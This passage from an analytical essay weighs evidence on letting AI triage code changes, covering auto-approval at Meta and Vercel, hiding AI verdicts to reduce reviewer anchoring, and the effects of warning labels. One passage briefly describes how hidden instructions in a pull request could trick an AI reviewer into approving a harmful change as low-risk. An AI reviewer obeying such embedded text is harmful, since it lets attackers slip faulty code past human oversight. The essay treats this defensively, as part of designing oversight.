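Meta's experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. However, they were judging after the fact and could not examine harm that nobody had noticed.

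The two ratios stayed low when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of code changes to the safest 50%. This is mildly reassuring, but other parts of the system were changing at the same time, and the ratios are averages that include code changes from before the switch.

### Vercel compares low-risk changes with each other

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published a fairer comparison. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes software that labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to areas such as payments and security count as high risk and still need human approval. Changes to styling, documentation and tests usually count as low risk, and the software approves them automatically.

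Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed. The software had put both groups in the same category, unlike the groups compared in Meta's ratios.

People still decided which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have asked for a review when they were unsure. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with. The sample is also small. With no reverts in 671 unreviewed changes, their true revert rate could still be as high as 0.6%, compared with 0.39% for reviewed changes. Vercel is right that it measured no harm from skipping review, but it could easily have missed a modest increase in reverts.

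Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is a share of all 1,184, it comes to about 11 requests, or roughly one for every 50 changes that people read. Some of these requests were probably matters of taste, but a few of the 671 unread changes may have contained something a reviewer would have wanted fixed.

Review of high-risk changes seems to have improved under the new arrangement. The typical reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Labels need to produce this kind of improvement to pass the break-even test, though a concern is not necessarily a real fault. The time reviewers saved may not explain the rise in concerns. The security figure comes from what Vercel calls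 stage 2. If that means the second phase of the rollout, people still had to review every change, and the visible warning is a likelier explanation.

During that second phase, the software posted an advisory verdict and its reasons on each of Vercel's pull requests, and a person still had to approve the change. Phamous and colleagues give no figures on how carefully people read the changes marked low risk in those weeks. A comparison with the earlier phase, when the label was much less prominent, would have been useful evidence, even without random assignment.

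Only one incident led Vercel to undo a deployment. The software had marked the change involved as high risk, but a person reviewed and approved it.

### No review or a nominal one?

Before the experiment, more than half of the approvals at Vercel came without a comment, and 18% came within five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that "mandatory review was already theater". Intercom, a customer service software company, lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, it similarly argues that people who can't keep up will start to approve changes after a glance, and that some companies are drifting into this without admitting it. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* also describes reviewers who approve code without fully understanding it when a thorough review no longer seems worth the effort.

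If this is what happens to cleared changes, openly removing the reviewer has advantages. Authors don't have to wait for an approval that means little. A colleague who later finds a problem can see that no person read the code, instead of assuming that someone did. The company also has to decide which changes are safe enough to go unread, and can check that decision against how those changes turn out.

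However, a quick approval without comments can follow a real review. The reviews may have caught something in one of every 50 changes, so "theater" is too strong a word for them.

Intercom adds that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. Human review therefore lets some bad changes through, but when people review every change, they will have approved every one that causes an outage, no matter how many outages they prevent. The company also reports that engineers revert AI-written code about a tenth as often as human-written code. That comparison has the same weakness as Meta's ratios, because Intercom's people and agents may work on different tasks. It also concerns who wrote the code, not who reviewed it.

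Even useful reviews can take a lot of time. If reviewers at Meta had been preventing half of the incidents among the safest 50% of changes, dropping review would have added 35 incidents to the 35 that happened anyway during the three months of the 2023 test. At five minutes per change, those reviews would have taken about 7,500 hours, or more than 200 hours for each incident prevented. As in the invented code example, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the incident would have done.

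The case for having a person read changes is stronger when an attacker keeps adjusting a harmful change to get it past the software. Vercel removes hidden characters that could carry instructions to its AI and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It says that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved. But that change would be a harmful one labeled low-risk. Vercel limits the damage by always requiring a person to review changes to protected files, but this doesn't protect the rest of the code.

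DX objects for a different reason, which is that reviews also spread knowledge of the code through a team and teach junior programmers how experienced ones think. In a Microsoft study that DX cites, only 14% of review comments were about defects. Developers in DX's research wanted AI to point out risky changes but did not want it to merge code or take final responsibility. Meta's engineers acknowledge that people may learn less from each other as RADAR handles more changes. Shared learning is a good argument for careful reviews, but a colleague who approves a change after a glance learns very little from it.

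For small, easily reversible changes by trusted authors, openly removing human review therefore seems better than keeping a nominal one. Removing it is much harder to justify for code where a fault could stay hidden for months, though a nominal review offers little protection there either.

Some companies have sought a compromise that keeps a person responsible for each change. Stark describes a policy at the software company Ona under which a low-risk change needs only an AI agent's review, but the record also names the engineer who merged it. Intercom likewise expects the engineer who ships a change to monitor it and be ready to undo it. That person is usually the one who asked for the change, and so the least likely to see it with fresh eyes. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, now has a system modelled on RADAR that can approve pull requests from the project's maintainers,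 according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Under Meta's deferred review, an independent reviewer still reads the code, but only after it goes live. This works for faults that do little harm before the review and are easy to undo. In the invented shop, customers could already be downloading each other's orders by the time a colleague opened the change. That colleague would also be more likely to skim the code, knowing that the software had approved it and that it seemed to be running well.

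## Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided

A team that wants a person to review every change can hide the tool's verdict during the first reading. The reviewer examines the change and records an initial judgment. The tool shows its verdict only after that, and the reviewer may revise the judgment before it becomes final.

Hiding the software's verdict keeps it from pulling the reviewer toward the same answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The reviewer also has to search the whole change instead of just the places the software marked, and so has a better chance of finding a fault the software missed. The reviewer's initial judgment stays on record, so the team can see how often the reviewer and the software disagreed.

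A busy reviewer may glance at a change and click "approve" just to see the verdict. A reviewer who read the change carefully may defend their initial decision and dismiss a correct warning. Reading every change without knowing its label also uses up the time that triage was supposed to save.

### Delaying advice about a meal

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision to make people think. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

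Some people worked alone, and others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three more designs held the suggestion back. People gave their own answer first in "update", saw a processing message for 30 seconds in "wait", and had to click a button to see the suggestion in "on demand".

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back (three designs together) |
|---|---|---|---|
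| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding the suggestion back more than tripled the success rate on meals where the AI was wrong, and did not lower the overall success rate. But people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't show that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

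People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues warn that the designs mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for choosing the best complete replacement, where success with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. For finding the ingredient, the gains were similar, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The people who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice.

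### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer.

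When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered before seeing it. When the AI raised no flag, the rates were 7% and 8%, which were not significantly different. Hiding the output therefore weakened the influence of flags but had little visible effect on the influence of a missing flag, which matters more for a "probably safe" label. Among findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree, when the AI was wrong, radiologists missed 27% of those present if they saw the output at once and 25% if they answered first. The study had so few radiologists that it could easily have missed a real benefit. A missing flag on one of 33 findings is also much less reassuring than a label that clears the whole image.

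Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the ones the AI disagreed with. Some stubbornness was reasonable, because only about half of the AI's flags were right. But the AI was more accurate overall than either group (94%, against 91% and 90%), so the radiologists who answered first probably ignored some good advice. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image.

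Hiding the verdict could make reviewers less likely to want a second opinion when they disagree with the AI. When radiologists reported something that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. People seem to have wanted a further check because they noticed the disagreement while still making up their minds.

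### Giving up a correct first answer

People can also defer too easily to the verdict once they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. The participants rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witness statements.

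In that case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% gave the right one. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's rating first and responded to it straight away.

Few of those who had judged first adopted the AI's rating outright (10 of 74). Most of the lost accuracy came from people who settled on "medium". A code reviewer who moves halfway toward the AI's verdict might leave a comment instead of blocking the merge, and the fault would still go live.

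A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. First judgments were closer to the evidence when people made them before seeing wrong advice. But after seeing the advice, 31% of those who had judged first were right on all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of the others. People recorded their first judgments on a scale from 0 to 100 and their later ones in three categories, so the experiment can't show exactly how much accuracy they lost after seeing the advice.

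In other studies, people deferred less to recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested decision support for medical emergencies, participants switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation only twice. They also resisted correct recommendations, keeping 51 of the 66 wrong answers they had given before seeing one. By contrast, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with a mock academic conference, found no significant evidence that reviewers stick to their first scores. Those reviewers were weighing an author's response, which contains reasons, unlike a bare verdict.

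### How often the reveal has to change a mind

In the invented example of 1,000 code changes, reviewers who can't see the verdict catch the same 12 of the 20 harmful changes in their first pass as they would without labels. Of those 12, 9.6 are among the 16 harmful changes that were flagged and 2.4 are among the four that were cleared. When the verdict is revealed, the reviewers have a chance to find the 6.4 flagged harmful changes they missed.

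Let p be the share of those misses that they correct, and q the share of correct objections that they withdraw when they see a clearance. With r for the triage's catch rate and h for the reviewer's unaided catch rate, as before, the final catch rate is

h + r(1 − h)p − (1 − r)hq.

The middle term is the number of harmful changes reviewers catch only after seeing the flags, and the last is the number of correct catches they withdraw after seeing the clearances. If reviewers correct half of their misses and withdraw nothing, they catch 15.2 harmful changes, compared with 14 when they see the labels from the start. To do better than 14, they have to correct at least 31% of the misses. If they corrected only 5%, the rate at which the veterinary radiologists revised their answers, they would catch 12.3, and showing the labels from the start would work better.

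Hiding the verdict helps most when the triage is poor. With a triage that flags only 8 of the 20, visible labels reduced the total caught to 10. With hidden labels, reviewers who correct half of their misses and withdraw nothing catch 13.6. But if they also withdraw a third of their correct objections, roughly the net loss in Agudo's first experiment, they catch 11.2, fewer than with no triage.

Hiding the verdict takes reviewers more time. Suppose they spend five minutes on every change and, after the reveal, another 15 on each of the 114 flagged ones. That adds 28.5 hours to the 83 they would need anyway. With visible labels, reviewers made up for the extra minutes on flagged changes by spending less time on cleared ones. Hiding the labels lets the team catch 1.2 more harmful changes than showing them, or one for every 24 extra hours of review.

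### Second readers in medical imaging

Radiologists call software a concurrent reader if its results are available while they interpret the scan, and a second reader if they switch it on afterwards. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found concurrent reading faster, with "minimally poorer performance". The guide describes the comparisons for spotting nodules in chest CT scans as limited and their results as varied.

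Software used as a second reader does find things that people miss. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection* measured this with CT scans of the bowel. Experienced readers identified 57.5% of patients with polyps on their own and 64.4% after consulting the software, so they corrected about one in six of their misses. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 91% to 89%, not a significant change.

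That gain doesn't show that the order matters, because software often also helps when reviewers see its output from the start. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* lists 12 chest-imaging studies in which physicians saw the AI's output while reading the images. The share of disease they detected rose in 11 studies and stayed the same in the other. Averages like these can hide a drop in detection on the cases the software missed, as happened in the mammogram experiments.

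The Swedish screening trial combined the two arrangements by showing radiologists the risk score from the start but the AI's marks only after a first reading. A software team could similarly show reviewers a risk score and hold back the AI's line comments until after a first review, though a low score would still amount to a "probably safe" label.

### Tests with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The clinicians diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps, some after seeing the AI's analysis and others before. In both groups, the AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and differed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

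Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly.

Anchoring probably helped the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first, because the AI alone scored 87%. A trial in which the AI is usually better than the person favours showing its answer early, and this one did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians who answered first still used the advice, and their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This suggests that people revise more readily when the software explains a disagreement than when it shows only a flag.

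Six of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer first failed to follow the instructions on at least one case. Some pasted in the case description without any answer of their own. With those six excluded, answering first took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI answered first. Reviewers with a long queue will probably depart from the procedure more often than these trial volunteers did.

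The clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% otherwise. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that grade work after seeing an earlier score. If a triage model can read the reviewer's first-pass judgment, its agreement is weak evidence that the judgment is correct.

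Another experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), used questions to make people think. In it, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, one had to consider what would happen if a step changed, one did both, and one did neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. But the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if questions, not with having no questions.

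In another analysis in the same paper, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions. This analysis also reverses other results, such as whether people did better on tasks with errors or without them, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Unless they resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

### What programmers want

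There is little direct evidence from code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a forcing step when programmers accept an agent's code, aimed at those who are working quickly. Its case for the step rests on Buçinca's experiment. The advice to target fast workers comes from a study of 20 programmers, and according to the text, nobody has tested whether it carries over to changes made by autonomous agents.

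Programmers mostly want to see the automated verdict before they decide. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners about reviewing agents' changes, and seven of them returned to help design a better tool. Their design rates the risk of each file and each line and includes an automated "judge". Of 43 people who later watched a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. Nobody measured whether reviewers would find more faults with it. A team that wanted reviewers to decide first would have to hide all of the tool's ratings until then.

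*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that compared reviews led by AI with reviews in which developers asked the AI for help when they wanted it. Most developers preferred the AI to lead when the code was unfamiliar or the risk was low. Some wanted to lead themselves when they knew the code well or it was critical. The preference makes sense, but it means developers would see the AI's opinion first when they know the code least and are therefore least able to notice the AI's mistakes.

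Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who check an AI's proposal become anchored to it, but that taking the AI away leaves the expert without any support. A team can keep some of that support by hiding only the AI's judgment and leaving the evidence on the screen.

### What forensic examiners see, and when

Forensic scientists have worked out which information to hold back and for how long. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such effects in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

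A confession doesn't help an examiner judge whether two prints match, so a laboratory can withhold it permanently. The examiner does need the suspect's fingerprint for the comparison, but after seeing it may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner therefore analyses the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because of the Mayfield case, in which the laboratory had matched a print to the wrong man, an error that investigators blamed on circular reasoning.

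An expanded version ranks all the relevant information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for instance, studies the disputed document before looking at the suspect's writing. By the same criteria, a code reviewer would start with the code and the request behind it and see the triage verdict last.

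Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* responds with a mathematical model by Bill Thompson. In the model, irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection is stronger for triage because the verdict is informative about the code, which is a reason to reveal it eventually. The forensic experiments show that context sways experts, but they don't measure whether delaying relevant information makes the final decision more accurate.

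### A protocol for one pull request

Suppose a colleague has to review the agent's new page for downloading customers' orders, the one without a permission check. The software examines the code first and stores its verdict where the colleague can't see it. Because the verdict already exists, the colleague's answer can't influence it.

| Material | Before the first-pass judgment |
|---|---|
| The developer's request and the changed code | Visible |
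| Test results, with a list of what each test covers | Visible |
| Other pages that handle customers' orders | Visible |
| Verdict, risk score and coloured badge | Hidden |
| The AI reviewer's comments and how many there are | Hidden |
| Review level, such as "Lite" | Hidden |
| Place in the queue | Random, or by time of arrival |

Listing what the tests cover makes it easier to see that none of them tries to download another customer's orders.

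The colleague then records a decision (approve, request changes or can't tell), any faults and where they are, and the most serious risk they considered and how they checked it. For this page, a good entry would be "Can one customer get another's orders? Logged in as a second customer and tried." Writing only "looks fine" shows that the first pass was a formality. The tool saves the record with the exact version of the code, and the colleague can add to the record later but not change what is already there.

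After the reveal, the next step depends on both judgments.

| First-pass judgment | Software's verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Cleared | The change merges. |
| Approve | Flagged | The colleague investigates the software's reason, then requests a fix or writes down why the flag is wrong. |
| Request changes | Cleared | The objection stands until the developer fixes the fault or shows that it isn't one. |
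| Request changes | Flagged | The developer fixes the fault, and the colleague checks whether the software found a different one. |

If the colleague can't tell, someone who knows the code better makes a separate first-pass judgment before either of them sees the verdict.

The rules treat the two verdicts differently because a flag can give the reviewer something new to examine, while a clearance contains no evidence that an objection is mistaken. Requiring evidence before anyone withdraws an objection should keep q low. If a serious disagreement remains, a third person decides, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. Ideally, that person reads both arguments without knowing which came from the software.

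With the verdict hidden, a colleague who would have spotted the missing permission check won't stop looking for it because of a mistaken clearance. If both the colleague and the automated system miss it, the page still merges. Hiding the verdict can preserve the scrutiny a reviewer would have given anyway, but it can't make a weak reviewer better.

When the agent submits a revised version, the old verdict no longer applies. The software has to examine the new code, and the colleague should record a judgment on the revision before seeing the new verdict.

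### Measuring the unaided catch rate

First-pass records show how well people review without the software's help, a number most teams don't have. In Everett's trial, the 75% score without AI came from the first answers of the clinicians who then saw the AI's analysis, so the researchers didn't need a separate group to measure it.

For code, it is hard to know how many changes were harmful. Suppose a team keeps records for 5,000 changes, and specialists investigate every change the software flagged and confirm that 80 are harmful. If reviewers had already objected to 48 of those 80 in their first pass, their unaided catch rate on flagged harmful changes is 60%. Suppose reviewers also found 12 harmful changes that the software had cleared, bringing their total to 60. If reviewers and software miss faults independently, those 60 are about 60% of all the harmful changes, so there were about 100,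 and about eight got past both.

Their misses probably aren't independent. In Yang and colleagues' data, people did better on the bugs the best agent also found, so the calculation would have overstated the human catch rate by about five points. It would overstate the rate further if only the original reviewers followed up the flags, because a fault they missed twice would not be counted. Planted defects avoid both problems, since the team knows how many there are. The estimate can also be too low if reviewers put less effort into the first pass because they know a verdict is coming.

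The same records show how people respond to the verdict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement is uninformative when the person and the AI initially gave the same answer. Reliance is visible only when their initial answers differed, and those cases have four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Kept the first answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
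| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Withdrawing a sound objection because the software cleared the change is one form of over-reliance, and q is the rate at which reviewers do this. Finding a missed fault after a flag is one form of correct reliance, and its rate is p. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. The switch fraction alone can mislead here, because good and bad switches both raise it.

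A team could also show the verdict from the start on a random half of its changes. Comparing those decisions with the first-pass judgments on the other half would measure how much an advisory label changes the catch rate. Comparing the final decisions in both halves would show whether hiding the verdict improves them enough to justify the extra step.

### When the queue gives the verdict away

Hiding the label achieves little if reviewers can work out the verdict. In a queue sorted by risk, anyone who has reached the 500th of 1,000 changes knows that the software cleared that change.

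A much weaker clue can be almost as informative as the label itself. Suppose the tool sends 90% of flagged changes to a reviewer within an hour but only 10% of cleared ones. Reviewers will soon notice that the early requests are more often suspicious. In the invented example, 809 changes arrive after the first hour, and 5.2 of them are harmful. That is about one in 155, compared with one in 220 for changes with a visible clearance and one in 50 for all changes together.

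Other parts of the process also reveal the verdict. If only flagged changes need two approvals, a reviewer can infer from a request for one approval that the software cleared the change. If a security specialist receives every flagged change, hiding the label from the specialist is pointless, and other reviewers can infer that the software cleared theirs. If an agent's commit message mentions fixing the AI reviewer's comments, the human reviewer can see that the AI had comments.

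Reviewing changes in random order, or in order of arrival, removes the biggest clue to the verdict, which is a change's position in the queue. A dangerous change may then wait behind 50 harmless ones, but if nothing merges before review, the only harm is a delay in repairing it.

To save time, a team might want to hide verdicts on only some changes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they would improve the decision most. But if the software chose those cases by risk, reviewers could infer its verdict from whether they were asked for a first-pass judgment. The team can instead choose cases at random or by a fixed rule, such as every change to payment or login code, which reveals only what the reviewer can already see from the file names.

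## Marking only the risky changes

A team that finds that hiding verdicts slows review too much could instead drop the "probably safe" label. Its triage tool would put a warning on risky changes and nothing on the rest. Reviewers might still infer that a change without a warning has passed, because the tool examines every change. A missing warning can do harm, as when radiologists caught fewer cancers that software had left unmarked. The most direct tests of whether people treat a missing warning as approval used news headlines.

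### Headlines without a warning

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began putting a "disputed" tag on stories that fact-checkers had found to be false. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how such tags affect people's ratings of headlines without one. In the first study, 5,271 online workers in the US rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw a tag on six of the 12 false headlines.

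People rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. In the same group, the average rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases are tiny but statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that they were about a third as large as the tag's effect.

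The second study used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the headline's picture. In it, 1,568 people who share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
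|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Warning stamps on some headlines made people 6.4 percentage points more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. The effect reversed slightly when true headlines had stamps too.

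The researchers also use a probability model to show that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for all 32. In the group with both stamps, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp carried no information. People were right to trust unstamped headlines more on average, but this misled them about the four false ones. Similarly, a reviewer can be right to trust unmarked code changes more on average and still be misled about the risky ones that were not marked.

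The warnings help overall only if enough false headlines get one. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third, the warnings will increase both the spread of false news and average belief in it. The break-even formula for code labels gives 32% for the sharing results and only 21% for the belief results, so a third is a cautious figure.

They also suspect that warnings on outright fabrications make subtler distortions look more credible, though they didn't test this. In code, a tool that is good at spotting leaked passwords might similarly make a missing permission check look approved.

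### Other tests of the effect

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) found that tagging some headlines had no statistically significant effect on belief in untagged ones. Most of their 2,994 participants saw nine headlines, six of them false, and some groups saw tags on four of the false ones. Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the tags read "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they read "Rated false". The effect was 0.03 on the same scale in an early version of Pennycook's study. The estimates are therefore consistent, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment wasn't precise enough to detect an effect that small.

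Labels on AI-made pictures had a similar effect in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,354 people judged claims in social media posts with AI-made or human-made pictures. When the AI-made pictures were labelled "AI-Generated", people believed more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures and fewer of the true claims that came with labelled ones. The label described only how the picture was made, but people treated it as a verdict on the claim, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

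The effect is probably real, and larger when the warnings are easy to notice. But the participants were judging short posts in a survey, while a code reviewer can read the whole change. That might make a missing warning matter less in code review. It might also matter more, because reading a change takes effort and a missing warning gives the reviewer a reason to skip it.

### Why the share of flagged changes matters

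How much a reviewer can learn from a missing warning depends partly on how many changes the tool flags. Let F be the share of all changes that it flags and r its catch rate, as before. Compared with an average change, an unmarked one is

(1 − r)/(1 − F)

times as likely to be harmful. The top of the fraction is the share of harmful changes left unmarked, and the bottom is the share of all changes left unmarked. A tool that flagged changes at random would have r equal to F, and a missing warning would mean nothing.

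In the invented example of 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, the tool flags 114. The table also shows a tool that flags very few changes and one that flags half.

| Changes flagged | Harmful changes among them | Harmful changes among the unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 66 |
| 114 | 16 | about 1 in 220 |
| 500 | 19 | 1 in 500 |

A tool that flags only ten changes can't make the others look much safer. Even if all ten were harmful, ten more harmful changes would remain among the 990 unmarked ones, or one in 99. Meta's warning on the riskiest 5% of changes is a real example. In the company's 2023 test, a change outside that group was only about 22% less likely than average to cause an incident.

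A reviewer who knows that the tool examines every change can treat a missing warning as a "safe" label, even if the word "safe" never appears on the screen. If the tool catches most harmful changes without flagging nearly everything, a missing warning is good evidence of safety, and reviewers have reason to relax. A tool whose missing warnings are weak evidence would give them less reason to relax, but it would also leave most of the harmful changes for them to find.

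But reviewers rarely know r. Someone used to a tool that flags 10% of changes and catches most of the harmful ones might be just as reassured when a tool that flags only 1% gives no warning. No experiment on code review appears to have varied the share of flagged changes to see whether reviewers adjust.

### The browser padlock

Web browsers long marked the safe case instead. From the 1990s they displayed a padlock when a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. The padlock certified only the connection, and a thief's site can be encrypted too. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) used HTTPS.

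When Google decided to replace the padlock, it cited outside research and a survey by its own staff. That survey, *It builds trust with the customers* (Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), asked 1,880 American Chrome users to choose every meaning that the padlock had. Seventy percent included the correct one, a secure connection, but only 11% chose that alone. The padlock meant that the website was secure to 74% of users, and that it was safe to enter data there to 51%.

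The padlock had also become too common to distinguish sites. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but by 2023 over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. Google announced that in September 2023 Chrome would replace the padlock with a "tune" icon, commonly used for settings, and that on iPhones it would remove the padlock entirely. Chrome would no longer mark connections as safe, but it would still warn about unencrypted ones.

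The survey suggests how people first react to such a change. Participants looked at a page from an unfamiliar online shop and said whether they would probably continue with an order. With the padlock, 74% said yes, compared with 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Only 6% mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason for their judgment. People used to the padlock took its absence as a bad sign, unlike the people who saw warnings on some headlines and took the lack of a warning on others as a good sign.

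How reviewers interpret an unmarked change therefore depends on what they expect to see. If a software team removed a familiar "safe" badge, its reviewers might check unmarked changes more carefully at first, then relax as they got used to the new display. A two-week trial could make the design look better than it is.

Participants then saw in Chrome's information panel that the connection was secure. Among those who had mentioned the missing padlock, the share willing to order rose from 21% to 78% in the group with the tune icon and from 17% to 78% in the group with no icon. Some of this increase was reasonable, because they may have thought the connection was unencrypted, but a secure connection is no evidence that an unknown shop is honest.

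As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether people have become better at avoiding fraudulent sites since the padlock was removed. In an earlier Google experiment, users with a neutral icon opened the site controls more often and didn't express confusion, but that doesn't show whether they were safer. A survey reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in November 2023 found that only 7% of 463 respondents knew what the padlock meant, but it didn't measure the effect of replacing the icon. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to real browsing, where people think less about icons and may be more eager to buy.

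### Choosing what to show on a code change

A team could mark every change as cleared, flagged or not checked, so that the reviewer can tell a change that passed from one that the tool skipped or hasn't reached yet. Delays can matter. According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took over three days to tag a false story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and during that time the story looked like any other.

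The "TRUE" stamps are the best evidence for marking every change, since they ended the undeserved trust in unstamped headlines. But every "TRUE" stamp in that experiment was correct, so it didn't test how people respond to a false headline stamped "TRUE", the equivalent of a wrongly cleared change. Radiologists who saw false "Normal" labels missed many more cancers, so marking every change may just shift misplaced trust from unmarked changes to those wrongly marked safe.

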